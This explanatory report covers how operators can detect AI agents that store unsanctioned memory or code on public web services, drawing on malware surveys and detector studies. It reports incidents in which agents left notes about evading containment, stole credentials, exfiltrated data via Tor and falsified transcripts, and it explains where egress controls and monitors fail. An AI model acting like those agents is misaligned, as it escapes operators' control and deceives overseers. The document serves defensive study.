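# Detecting AI agents that store memory or code on public web services

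## How an agent can keep memory outside its sandbox, and who can see it

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. It reads its instructions, calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next call. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A run, which product manuals usually call a session, is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to shutdown.

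Suppose a small company asks a coding agent to update an old web application to use a newer version of a software library. The job involves two hundred files and won't fit into one run. Near the end of the first run, the agent writes a short file, PROGRESS.md, listing the files it has converted, the two tests that still fail and what to try next. This is an ordinary handover note, and whether the company should worry about it depends mostly on where the agent puts it.

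### Why agents forget

Agents forget for two separate reasons, and people tend to run them together.

The first is the context window, the text that a model can take in at one time, including instructions, source files and tool results. Enlarging the window has limited benefit. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as the window fills. It attributes this partly to the architecture, because every token (a word or piece of a word) attends to every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairwise relationships. Developers therefore reduce what the window holds. One method is compaction, in which the model summarises its history when the window is nearly full, and the software starts a fresh window from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries over the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. If the summary omits the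 two failing tests, the agent loses that information before the run ends.

The second reason is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach and that the operator (whoever runs the agent) means to discard afterwards. GitHub, the code-hosting site, gives its Copilot cloud agent a temporary environment for each session and then destroys it, "ensuring that no state persists between runs", according to GitHub's *Application card*. Anthropic's engineers say the core challenge of long-running agents is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*.

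Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a looser sandbox for Claude Code, which restricts the files that shell commands on the user's own computer can change and the network hosts they can contact. By default, the agent can write to the project directory, so a PROGRESS.md file saved there remains after the run ends, without leaving the sandbox.

External state consists of notes, data, credentials or code that an agent stores outside its sandbox, where a later or parallel run can read them.

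### Taking notes is normal

Developers want agents to take notes, and they build tools for it. Anthropic's guide recommends that agents keep a to-do list or a NOTES.md file outside the context window. Its main example is Claude playing Pokémon. The agent kept tallies across thousands of game steps and drew maps of the regions it had explored, without any prompting about how to structure its memory. After each context reset, it read its notes and continued playing.

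Anthropic's *Memory tool* makes this habit a product feature. Claude gets a directory of files that persist between sessions, and the developer's application carries out every read and write, so the developer decides where the files are stored. The standard instruction is to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that an interruption could come at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic suggests that the first session create a feature checklist and a progress log similar to PROGRESS.md, and that every later session read both at the start and update the log at the end.

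Researchers have begun to treat agent memory as a subject of its own. *Memorix* (2026) uses "agent memory" for any state that survives across turns and sessions, including rule files such as AGENTS.md that the software loads in full before the loop begins. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, notes that written memory provides checkpoints for resuming work and lets overseers inspect and constrain what is stored. The second benefit deserves more weight than it usually gets, because an operator who provides a good place for notes can also read them. *Always-On Agents* (2026) raises the harder governance questions of how retained state authorises later behaviour, how it spreads across sessions, users and agents, and how to repair it once it is stale or poisoned.

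Agents write notes for later so often that an alarm triggered by every note would go off constantly. A useful alarm has to consider where the note is stored, who can read it and whether the operator allowed it. Memory is ordinary when the operator provided or approved the location, and unsanctioned when the operator did not authorise the storage, even if the contents are mundane. An approved memory directory can still hold something dangerous, so whether storage is permitted is a separate question from whether it is harmful.

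GitHub's cloud agent is an ordinary case. It can reach only the repository (the project's store of files and their history) in which it is preparing a change, and it can upload to only one branch, a separate line of work that a human reviews before merging. Each commit, or saved change, is signed and lists Copilot as author and the person who set the task as co-author. Since March 2026, each commit also links to the full session logs, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced. Claude Code on the web has a similar restriction. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that relays the agent's connection to GitHub and checks that the agent is uploading only to the configured branch before attaching the real credential.

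Under either system, the company's PROGRESS.md sits on a known branch, next to the code, with a name on it. If the agent instead puts the file in a new public repository, under an account that nobody assigned to the job, the storage is unsanctioned, even though the file's contents are identical.

### Who the note is for

External state has three uses. An agent may store memory to reread later in the same run, after compaction. It may leave material for later runs, so that the next one can resume at file 141 instead of starting over at file 1. Or it may post messages to other agents running at the same time.

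These are ways of using a file, so the same note can shift from one to another without being edited. OpenAI found this when it reviewed its training records after a 2026 incident in which agents left notes in a shared package store. Agents had first written notes into shared infrastructure as external memory, or just to test a system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and began using the same place to collaborate. OpenAI trains its models to talk to one another through a collaboration tool it provides, but these agents had improvised their own channel.

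For the same reason, it is hard to infer an agent's intent from a note such as "Next: fix the login test", which doesn't identify its intended reader. The essay *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* discusses a press report that an OpenAI agent had left notes "for future versions of itself", a phrase that could mean two things. The reader could be the same agent later in its work, after compaction, which would be routine apart from what the notes said. Or it could be an agent on an unrelated task, which would be much more worrying if the writer meant to help it. The essay leans towards a mundane explanation, because agents leave notes everywhere, and one that has already wandered out of its sandbox will leave them wherever it is. That seems right as a starting assumption, though only the agent's recorded reasoning could settle the question.

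### Why a public website is hard to police

A legitimate web service here means a public site with ordinary users, such as GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin, Google Drive, or Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Criminals have long used such sites as cover. Some malware uses them as dead drops, where one party leaves material for another to collect so that the two never connect directly.

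MITRE's *Web Service* (2017), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, explains why attackers use public web services. Machines on a network probably connect to these services already, so one more connection is hard to distinguish from normal traffic, and the services encrypt traffic in transit. The problem is worse with a coding agent, because the agent needs the site to do its job. GitHub's firewall limits its agent's internet access but always allows the hosts through which the agent works with GitHub. Docker's *Policies*, documentation for a sandboxing product, warns that allowing github.com allows any content on that domain, including whatever its users post.

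Accounts on public web services are often free, and blocking an entire site would disrupt other people's work. The stored data also outlasts the sandbox. An operator can wipe a virtual machine in seconds but can't wipe a page on another company's servers the same way. After agents under test misbehaved on the open internet in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

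When the agent at the company with the old web application saves PROGRESS.md, the office network carries an encrypted upload to github.com, whether the file goes to the approved branch or the stray repository. This makes the two hard to tell apart from network traffic.

### Five places where traces can appear

**The transcript** is the record of an agent's actions, the tool results and, where available, its reasoning. It shows an observer the command that created the stray repository, the text of the file, and perhaps a sentence about why the agent wanted it. No other source shows the agent's intent as directly. But transcripts can be incomplete and hard to review. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the OpenAI incident. Each was so long that the investigators had to leave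 much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. Outsiders rarely get to read such records.

**The host machine**, the computer on which the agent runs, holds files, running processes, stored credentials and settings. Someone looking there can see which program opened the connection and may find a local copy of PROGRESS.md. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a security firm's study of what agents leave on a computer, found that the settings show which projects and outside services the user has marked as trusted and whether the agent needs approval for sensitive actions. If the stray repository isn't on the trusted list, that is a clue that the agent lacked permission to use it. The host can't show who reads the file after it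 leaves the machine. If the host is a temporary container, the evidence is deleted with it unless a sensor has already copied the records elsewhere.

**The network boundary** is where operators place egress controls, the rules or devices that limit what traffic may leave. Many use an allowlist, which blocks all destinations except those listed. An observer here sees destinations, times, volumes and failed attempts. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) says that a blocked request adds a warning to the agent's proposed change, where the reviewer will see it. Unusual routes are also noticeable. Data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, triggered AISI's alarm on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began. Ordinary traffic to an allowed site is harder to assess. Claude Code's built-in proxy decides by hostname and does not inspect encrypted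 connections, so it can't distinguish the approved branch from the stray repository. Operators can install a proxy that decrypts traffic, but this adds complexity.

**The service provider's logs** can record which account created the repository, the network address it used, and who later fetched the file. They may be the only record of a later run reading the note. But the provider doesn't know what the operator allowed, and may not know that the account holder is an agent. To GitHub, both versions of PROGRESS.md are uploads by a user with a valid login. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had only part of the evidence until they shared their findings. OpenAI had found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and both investigations had turned up the same third-party storage account.

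**The public page itself** is open to anyone who finds it, including its contents, its timestamps and, on a code host, the history of every change. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn from this. HiddenLayer, a security company with no inside access, catalogued 544 objects from two open Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used, retrieved 510 of them, and could reconstruct parts of the operation command by command. But the material covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and much of it was encrypted. HiddenLayer also could not say why the agent kept repeating work as if it had no lasting memory. Limited context windows, sandboxes that reset, or several copies running in parallel would each explain it. A stranger who finds PROGRESS.md on a public page has even less to go on, since GitHub is full of such files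 and most of them are ordinary to-do lists.

### What kinds of evidence exist

The public evidence on detection comes from malware surveys and experiments with detectors. The surveys show that attackers can hide stored data and instructions on public services, and which services they favour, but a person designed that malware and chose the site in advance. The experiments measure how well detectors perform, including their false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases they wrongly flag. Those results hold for the traffic the researchers collected, and an office full of coding agents may produce quite different traffic.

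Controlled tests can separate what an agent can do when asked (capability) from what it tends to do unasked (propensity). Most of the worry about unsanctioned memory concerns propensity, which is harder to measure because the test has to give the agent an opportunity to store memory without suggesting that it do so. Product documentation describes what a control should do, but only testing or an incident will show whether the control works against a capable agent.

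Incident reports are the closest we have to direct evidence, since they record what agents stored, where they stored it and how they were detected. They come mostly from the organisations involved, which choose what to publish, and they cover only the cases that somebody noticed. An agent that kept a progress file in a repository and did nothing else unusual would probably not appear in any of them.

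## Surveys of malware that communicates through public web services

The stray PROGRESS.md poses a problem that malware researchers encountered long ago. Malware is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on, and it usually needs a command-and-control channel to receive instructions and return results. An attacker can rent a server for this, but defenders collect and block the addresses of such servers. Few companies are willing to block a public service such as Google Drive, so attackers can use one as the channel instead. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Yao, Fuller and colleagues (2023) traced malware's use of public sites back to 2007.

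### Which way the information moves

MITRE's catalogue divides the technique into three, according to what passes through the site.

With a dead drop resolver, the attacker uses a public page only to post the address of a server. The malware reads the page and then connects to that server directly. MITRE gives the example of MiniDuke, an espionage tool with components that looked on Twitter for their server's address, either at the start or when the built-in addresses failed.

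In a two-way channel, both instructions and results pass through the site, and the malware may never contact the attacker's own server. The malware family CALENDAR, which MITRE lists as an example, exchanged commands and responses as events in Google Calendar.

A one-way channel carries only instructions to the malware, which sends its results by another route or not at all. MITRE puts HAMMERTOSS in this group. HAMMERTOSS is a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker continuing access) that fetched its instructions from Twitter and GitHub.

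Of MITRE's three categories, the two-way channel is the closest match for PROGRESS.md in a stray repository, since agents both write to the site and read from it. Even this category doesn't fit very well, because MITRE's definitions all assume an adversary on one side and a compromised machine on the other. The writer and reader of PROGRESS.md may be two runs of the same agent, and the file contains a list of converted files rather than a command.

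### How common the practice is

The broadest count comes from *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023), by Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence and detection. It covers more than 400 malware families (groups of closely related programs), using data from 2021 and 2022. A quarter of the families used a legitimate web service somewhere in their infrastructure, and 68.5% of those used more than one.

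Infostealers, which collect passwords and files and send them away, communicated through public web services most often, at 37%. The figure was 17% for mobile malware, 15% for backdoors and remote-access tools, and 14% for loaders, which fetch other malware. The analysts' explanation is that an infostealer mostly needs somewhere to send the stolen data, and many buyers have little technical skill, so a free account suits them.

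Of the families that relied on public services, 47% sent stolen data out through them, 29% ran a full control channel there, 27% fetched further malware and 24% used dead drop resolvers, with some families doing more than one of these. Cloud storage was the most popular kind of service, with 43 families. Recorded Future includes Pastebin in that category, where it ranked slightly above Google Drive. Messaging apps, mainly Telegram, came second with 30 families.

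Most of the data came from the company's own malware-analysis system, which biases the count towards threats it could already recognise. The analysts also left out ransomware and cryptocurrency miners. Such a sample would miss families that hide unusually well on public sites, so 25% could be too low for malware as a whole, but the data can't show whether it is.

Recorded Future expected the practice to grow but admitted that "the lack of comparable reporting" prevented it from demonstrating a trend. The earlier figure it cites, 9% from the security firm Anomali in 2016, is a share of individual files instead of malware families. As a security company, Recorded Future has an obvious interest in a growing threat, but its analysts also concede that threat feeds, the lists of bad addresses that defenders subscribe to, can't deal with sites like these, because listing a popular service would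 block its ordinary users too.

Yao and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, provided better evidence of a trend by sampling at random. They took 1,000 Windows malware files from each of the years 2020, 2021 and 2022 from VirusTotal, a large archive of suspicious files. The number that relied only on public web services rose from 53 in 2020 to 141 in 2021 and 173 in 2022, which is the 226% rise reported in the paper's abstract. Most of the rise happened between 2020 and 2021. Across all three years, 86.6% of the files used only servers that the attackers controlled.

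These numbers don't contradict Recorded Future's figure of one quarter. This survey counted files, while Recorded Future counted each malware family once, so families with many files have more weight here.

Yao's group also had to distinguish malware that uses a site from malware that only contacts it. They built a tool, Marsea, that runs the malware and simulates the replies it expects, so the analysis can continue even after the original page is gone. Marsea then tracks what the malware does with the data. In a test on 20 files that the researchers had also analyzed by hand, it found 40 of the 43 uses of a site.

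Netskope, a cloud-security company that collaborated on the study, contributed 7,000 more files that it suspected of using public services as channels. Even among these preselected malware files, 32% contacted a well-known site only to check that the internet connection worked. Across all 10,000 files, Marsea confirmed 893 that actually used such services. These files came from 97 malware families and used 29 sites.

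*Abuse of Cloud-Based and Public Legitimate Services* (2023), a systematic review from Cardiff University, covers 91 academic and industry studies published between 2008 and July 2023. The services studied include cloud storage, social networks, Slack, GitHub, Pastebin, YouTube, webmail, Discord, Telegram, and mobile push notification services. Larger services tended to have more reported cases, but Instagram, with over 1.6 billion users, had only one, while Dropbox, Slack and Pastebin had far more than their size would predict. The review counts both real attacks and researchers' demonstrations, so it shows which services malware can communicate through better than it shows how often attackers choose them. Only 7 of the 91 studies dealt with detection.

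### What attackers do on GitHub

Recorded Future's *Flying Under the Radar* (2024) covers only GitHub, the site of most interest for coding agents. Attackers mostly use it to store malware for later download, which resembles normal use of the site. They also commonly use it for dead drop resolvers, pages that give malware an internet address to contact. GitHub's staff can hardly tell that an address in a text file is malicious without knowing which program will read it, so these pages tend to stay up.

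Full control channels are relatively uncommon on GitHub, and most of the known ones belong to state-backed groups. SLUB, a backdoor that the security company Trend Micro described in 2019, read its commands from a GitHub snippet and posted the results to a private Slack workspace. Recorded Future also classifies HAMMERTOSS as full control, while MITRE classifies it as one-way. The classification depends on how much of the operation the analyst considers.

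The company suggests that malware rarely uses GitHub for two-way communication because GitHub is less flexible than a rented server and its version history could expose the attacker's activities. It also cites file-size limits as a reason that attackers make limited use of GitHub to exfiltrate stolen data. None of these reasons would deter an agent. Version history is useful for progress notes, and a block on files over 100 MB doesn't affect a text file of a few kilobytes. That malware rarely uses two-way channels on GitHub is therefore weak evidence about what agents will do there.

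### What the attacker gains and gives up

In *C&C-as-a-Service*, Lehtiö (2015), then at the Finnish security company F-Secure, described how attackers benefit from running command and control through public web services. The attacker gets reliable, encrypted hosting that somebody else maintains. The victim's employer can't block the site without blocking its own staff, and the network logs contain no suspicious address for an investigator to find. Lehtiö considered network-level detection impossible in most such cases unless the organisation decrypts its traffic, though he allowed that heuristics "may enjoy some success". Researchers have since tested this possibility with trained classifiers.

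In return, the attacker gives up control of the evidence. The provider probably keeps logs, which investigators can request. On a rented server, an attacker can see who visits and block researchers, but on Twitter a researcher can watch the attacker's account for as long as it exists without the attacker being able to tell.

Web services also tend to keep old material. Google Groups kept the messages and later edits of the people behind one trojan, and researchers used them to reconstruct the group's activity. In another case, a storage provider recovered files that the attackers had deleted. Public view counts are sometimes enough to estimate past activity, as analysts did for the Janicab malware using the daily views of the YouTube videos it used.

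In a more recent case, a member of APT37, a North Korean espionage group, used the same GitHub repository for over two years and regularly deleted files from it. Recorded Future reports that researchers recovered the deleted files, built a timeline going back to October 2020, and found previously unknown targets.

Researchers can also use one account to find content posted by another. Yao and colleagues started with one Pastebin post that malware had fetched, looked up the same user's other posts, followed a link from there to a second user, and got 76 more posts removed.

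Takedown is a weak defense because, as Lehtiö pointed out, an attacker can open another account in a few clicks, while the provider takes much longer to close one. Yao's group notified providers of 129 items that malware was still using. On average, Pastebin responded in one day, Discord in two, GitHub in 103 and Google in 138. By the time of the paper, providers had removed half of the items, and Georgia Tech (2023) later put the share at 79.8%. Some providers decline to act. According to Recorded Future, the gaming site Steam Community learned that malware was collecting server addresses from user profiles but put its users' freedom to share information first.

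The paper reports an average of 253 days between the creation of a page and the first appearance in VirusTotal of the malware that used it. The average was 59 days on Google Drive and 583 on GitHub. The overall average covers only items that were still online when the researchers looked, which favours long-lived ones. It is also measured from the page's creation, which may be well before any malware read it. Even with these reservations, public pages used by malware are unlikely to be detected quickly.

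### An AI provider's interface as the channel

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API, a programming interface for building AI assistants, to collect commands and leave results. Microsoft's incident responders found it during a July 2025 investigation of a network that intruders had occupied for several months. The backdoor did not use an AI model. OpenAI identified an account that the attacker had probably used, disabled it and its access key, and found that it had made only a limited number of calls to the interface.

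The responders noticed that some of Microsoft's own developer tools were loading unusual code. They searched other tools on the machines for the same sign and found files that led them to the backdoor. Microsoft does not mention a network alarm in its account, even though the backdoor had been contacting an outside company's servers.

SesameOp mostly applies an old technique to a new service. Recorded Future had already observed in 2023 that any service with a public interface for reading and writing data could serve as a go-between, and AI companies now run many such services. Microsoft offers defenders a query that shows which programs on their machines connect to OpenAI. The query works well on a server where no program should make such connections, but on a developer's laptop in late 2026, with several AI tools installed, it will return many legitimate ones.

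LAMEHUG, another recent case, does use a model. MITRE records that the malware prompted a Qwen model through Hugging Face to write one-line commands for collecting system information and documents, then ran them. It sent the stolen files to attacker-controlled servers.

Attackers still use older services. Those behind the destructive attacks on Poland in 2025 connected to Dropbox and Pastebin. Recorded Future (2026) lists an espionage campaign whose malware, TOUGHPROGRESS, used Google Calendar, as the CALENDAR malware did more than a decade earlier. According to MITRE, Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages in 2026, could search GitHub for replacement server addresses. Takedowns seem to make attackers switch services more than they stop them. Recorded Future (2025) describes a Russian state group that moved to another legitimate service after defenders disrupted its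 infrastructure. These individual cases don't show whether the percentages from 2021 and 2022 have changed.

### How far an agent resembles malware

The malware in these surveys is a finished program, so an analyst can take it apart, find the page address or account key inside, and give other defenders a fingerprint to search for. Marsea depends on this, since it needs only the malware file as input. An agent writes new commands in each run, so there may be no file to fingerprint. Two runs on the same task might use different sites, or only one of them might store anything.

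LAMEHUG weakens the contrast slightly because a model writes its commands, but the program around the model is fixed and always calls the same service. An agent also has a fixed part, the software that passes the model's commands to the machine. The agent's operator installed that software and can make it record every command, which a malware victim can't do with the malware.

The agent may also have a legitimate reason to use the site. Recorded Future recommends working out which parts of a company need GitHub and treating traffic to it from anywhere else as suspicious. If only developers use GitHub's programming interface, for example, a connection from the accounts department is worth investigating. MITRE similarly suggests watching for command-line tools and scripts that contact popular web services in an unusual context. But a coding agent is a script that contacts GitHub all day from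 a developer's machine. Rules like these would either flag everything it does or miss all of it once someone had added an exception for the agent.

Clues in a repository's content are no more useful for detecting agents. In a small comparison by Yao's group, README files averaged one line in eight malicious GitHub repositories and 91 lines in five legitimate ones that malware had borrowed from. But coding agents routinely write README files.

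An agent's operator can, however, predict legitimate uploads more easily than a company monitoring its staff. The company with the old web application can specify the one repository and branch its agent should upload to, whereas an employer can't know in advance which repositories a developer will need this month. The operator can therefore treat an upload to a second repository as an anomaly, even if its contents are innocent. This still requires a control that can identify the repository as well as the hostname.

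Then there is the matter of who is at the other end. The Cardiff review describes a cycle in which an attacker posts commands, the infected machines check for them, carry them out and report back. An agent that saves a progress file may have nobody posting commands and nobody waiting for a report. A later run might read the file, or it might sit there unread. (An attacker can of course direct an agent too, and then the malware picture applies again.)

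Malware that uses a public page to find another server, or to fetch more malware, will often contact a hostile server eventually, and older defences may catch it there. Yao's group followed several infections that began entirely on public sites and ended entirely on attackers' servers. An agent's progress note doesn't lead to a hostile server, so defenders lose some of these later chances to detect the activity. Recorded Future also suggests looking for regular check-ins. This suits a program that waits on a machine for orders, but an agent's run begins when someone gives it a task, so its visits to the site need not follow any timetable.

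One advantage of having no attacker is that nobody is watching for the takedown with a replacement account ready. But if the operator gives the next run the same task and access, that run could create another repository for the same reasons.

Purpose is harder to judge with agents. When Marsea finds that a file uses Pastebin, the researchers already know the file is malware and only have to determine what it uses Pastebin for. An investigator who finds a repository full of an agent's notes has to establish whether anyone did anything wrong. The surveys' percentages therefore don't apply to agents. They give the share of known malicious programs that use public sites, and there is no corresponding population of known malicious agents.

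Of the evidence used to investigate malware, the kind held by service providers applies best to AI agents. GitHub keeps the same logs and version histories for a coding agent's account as for a spy's, and the agents that stored material in public datasets in 2026 left similar records. Investigators still need to identify the account first, and malware often contains that information. With an agent, they would have to look in the transcript or on the host machine, if the operator kept either.

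## Experiments with detectors for such traffic

Lists of hostile addresses don't help when malware uses a popular cloud service, as Mulugeta pointed out in the conference talk *Detecting Cloud Command and Control*. Researchers have therefore built three kinds of detector that look for other signs. The first examines the program file before it runs. The second monitors the host machine, including which process contacts which service. The third analyses only network traffic for patterns such as regular timing or unusually large uploads. Most of these detectors are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into harmless and malicious.

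### The program file

The Cardiff group, whose review had found little work on detection, built its own detector, described in *Machine Learning Detection of Cloud Services Abuse as C&C Infrastructure* (Al lelah, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took Windows malware dated 2017 to 2021 from VirusTotal and kept the files that connected to a known public service, such as Dropbox, GitHub, Pastebin or Slack. They took harmless programs from the download sites CNET and SourceForge, keeping only those that connected to the internet and got a clean result from every antivirus engine on VirusTotal. This produced 3,067 malicious and 3,652 harmless files, and the researchers dropped the surplus harmless ones to make the classes equal.

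The researchers described each file with 38 features. Thirty-six came directly from the file's structure, mainly the header Windows uses to load the program, and included sizes, memory addresses and version numbers. They derived the other two, which recorded whether the file contained the domain name of a cloud service and whether it imported system functions that malware could use for command and control.

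A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best of the five learning algorithms. It reached 98.26% accuracy with 22 of the 38 features in ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remainder. In a separate test on 30% of the files, it caught 872 of 895 malicious programs and wrongly flagged 11 of 946 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.2%.

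These are good results, though for an easier problem than the paper's title suggests. The harmless programs had to use the internet but not Dropbox or GitHub, so the classifier learned to separate malware from ordinary downloads. Nobody tested whether it could separate malicious use of Dropbox from honest use. The feature that recorded cloud domain names was not among the final 22. Two older methods for detecting malware in general scored about 95% and 96% on the same files, so most of the accuracy probably has little to do with cloud services.

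The researchers also tested whether an attacker who knew the model completely could alter malicious samples to look harmless. They changed one feature at a time, skipping any change that would break the program. Most changes made little difference, but the worst reduced accuracy to 83.54% (84% in the abstract). That accuracy overstates how well the model detected the altered programs, because it also counts the harmless files, which were not altered. The number of malicious programs the model missed rose from 23 to 292 of 895, or about a third. The two older methods did worse in the same test, with accuracy falling to 69% and 54%.

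### Behaviour on the host

Malware can hide a lot inside an encrypted file, but it has to act once it runs. For the doctoral thesis *Detecting Abuse of Cloud and Public Legitimate Services as Command and Control*, Al lelah (2024) ran programs from the same sources in two sandboxes for five minutes each. The 99 features recorded which cloud services a program contacted, which system functions it called, what it changed on the machine and how much network activity it generated. A random forest reached 97.95% accuracy, missing 20 of 763 malicious programs and wrongly flagging 10 of 698 harmless ones.

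Al lelah selected the malware because it contacted cloud services, and some of the features record that contact. In this dataset, connecting to Google Docs therefore partly reflects how a program was chosen. Two earlier behavioural methods scored only 77% and 73% on the same data, and the selection may explain some of that gap.

Older host detectors assumed that a person causes legitimate traffic. The Cardiff review describes one that treated a connection to Twitter as suspicious unless a keystroke or mouse action came just before it. The reviewers objected that this could flag legitimate software that checks a service automatically. It would also flag nearly everything a coding agent does. Another detector compared a program's behaviour with templates made from known social-media bots, and had a false-positive rate of 29.6%.

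Security companies now write host rules specifically for AI agents. After agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the security company Elastic published a list of rules for customers to enable. Some raise an alert when an AI tool contacts an unusual domain, reads sensitive files, or encodes or splits up data before a network connection. Elastic recommends leaving its main alerts on even for approved coding assistants, because exempting a whole tool would also exempt any harmful action it takes. Elastic also replayed the intrusion with mock data to show how its software groups separate alerts into one case, but the replay didn't measure how often the rules would raise alerts on an ordinary working day. The rules also might not catch the stray PROGRESS.md, since coding agents routinely run Git and connect to GitHub.

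### Patterns in network traffic

Encryption often hides the contents of network traffic, so detectors rely heavily on traffic patterns. The traditional warning sign is beaconing, in which malware checks for instructions at regular intervals.

*Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* (Alageel and Maffeis, 2025) argues that regular timing is not enough to catch the malware used in long espionage campaigns, whose operators keep their traffic quiet. The paper's detector, EarlyCrow, summarises all the connections between two machines and adds context, such as how long data exchange pauses, how often web requests fail, and how many other machines contact the same destination. Upload volume was an ambiguous sign, because early in an infection the espionage malware tended to receive more data than it sent, while botnets (networks of infected machines under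 common control) tended to send more.

The researchers recorded malware in a commercial sandbox, added captures from a public archive, and tested EarlyCrow on malware families they had left out of training. EarlyCrow had a macro F1 score of 93.02% and a false-positive rate of 0.74%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malicious cases caught. The macro average gives the rare malicious class the same weight as the common harmless one.

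Encryption also had little effect on how well EarlyCrow detected known espionage malware. Its F1 score fell by only about one percentage point when it could no longer read web requests, while a comparison detector's fell by 17. This is a better result than Lehtiö's 2015 pessimism about network-level detection would suggest. But EarlyCrow looks for connections to a server that the attacker runs, partly by checking whether few machines on the network contact it. Many machines contact popular sites like GitHub, so by that measure a connection to GitHub looks innocent, and the 93% shouldn't be assumed to hold for channels on public services.

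Agent traffic has been studied less. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) found that standard intrusion-detection tools did not flag simulated agent traffic. This is weak evidence, because the tools did not flag the simulated malware either.

### Telling agents from people

Website owners want to tell agents from people for different reasons, partly to control scraping and partly to charge for it. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Seven AI browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Manus, each made about 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or post in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

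Browser properties, such as screen size and installed fonts, separated the eight groups only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.82. Typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour gave 0.9994, and combining the two sets gave a perfect score. People type slowly and unevenly, whereas some agents paste whole passages and others press keys a few milliseconds apart. The agents also scrolled in jumps. For comparison, the researchers tried Cloudflare's commercial bot detection, which detected one of the seven agents.

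A detector with a perfect score on a test this small may still make many errors. The test set would have contained about 110 human sessions, and a detector that makes no mistakes on that many could have a true error rate of nearly 3%. The test sessions also came from the same seven agents as the training sessions, and the researchers warn that future agents may behave more like people.

Three other studies address related questions. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares agents with people and with traditional web crawlers, using traffic timing, connection details and browser behaviour. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) collects agents' fingerprints on decoy sites. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to identify which model is driving a browser agent, with the surrounding software held constant.

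Such detectors might help a service provider, which often doesn't know that an account holder is an agent. They are less useful to the company whose agent saved PROGRESS.md, because the company already knows an agent is at work and needs to find out whether the upload was authorised. An agent that uploads through the command line also never moves a mouse or scrolls a page, so the strongest signals in *FP-Agent* would be missing.

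### False alarms when bad sessions are rare

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. In a hypothetical example, an organisation has a million sessions involving a public service, and an agent stores something without permission in ten of them. A detector that catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise nine correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

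The detector catches nine of the ten real cases but also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000. Its precision is therefore 9 divided by 10,009, or roughly 0.09%, and an analyst would look through more than a thousand alarms for each real case. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

The Cardiff file detector shows the same effect with measured error rates. In its test set, where almost half the files were malicious, nearly 99% of its alarms were correct. If it kept the same error rates on a million programs of which ten were malicious, fewer than 0.1% of its alarms would be correct, because false alarms on harmless programs would far outnumber the ten malicious ones.

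One remedy is to check fewer sessions. Suppose 2,000 of the million sessions come from sandboxes that should never write to the service, and that all ten bad sessions are among them. The same detector would raise about 20 false alarms if it checked only those 2,000.

In such a sandbox, the operator could also replace the classifier with a simple rule that raises an alarm on any upload. Assume that the rule detects every upload, and that a configuration mistake causes one in a thousand harmless sessions to upload something.

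| Sessions examined | Method | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Detector | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 2,000 from restricted sandboxes | Detector | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
| 2,000 from restricted sandboxes | Any upload raises an alarm | 10 | about 2 | 83% |

The improvement depends on how many of the bad sessions came from the restricted sandboxes. If only four of the ten did, the upload rule would catch those four and miss the other six. An operator also can't narrow the search this way for agents that need to upload as part of their job, as coding agents usually do.

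### From the laboratory to real machines

The example's assumption that a detector would still catch 90% of bad sessions in use is generous. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three published methods that detect malware from its behaviour. In sandbox tests, they caught about 95% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper then used about a million recordings that an anti-malware company had collected of programs running on real computers. At the same false-positive rate, detectors trained in a sandbox caught about 17% of the malware on these computers. Training on recordings from real computers raised this to about 49%, and further adjustments raised the two figures only to 22% and 52%.

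Part of the gap comes from the order in which defences operate. Simpler checks remove the obvious malware first, so a behavioural detector gets the difficult remainder. Allowing for this reduced the sandbox-trained detectors from 95% to about 60%. (It also means that the 17% is a share of malware that had already got past other defences, and not of all malware.)

The sandbox accounts for much of the rest. Related malware behaves almost identically from one sandbox run to the next, but varies a lot on real computers. Some malware also stops early when it detects a sandbox, so a classifier can learn that a very short recording means malware, a rule that is useful only in the laboratory.

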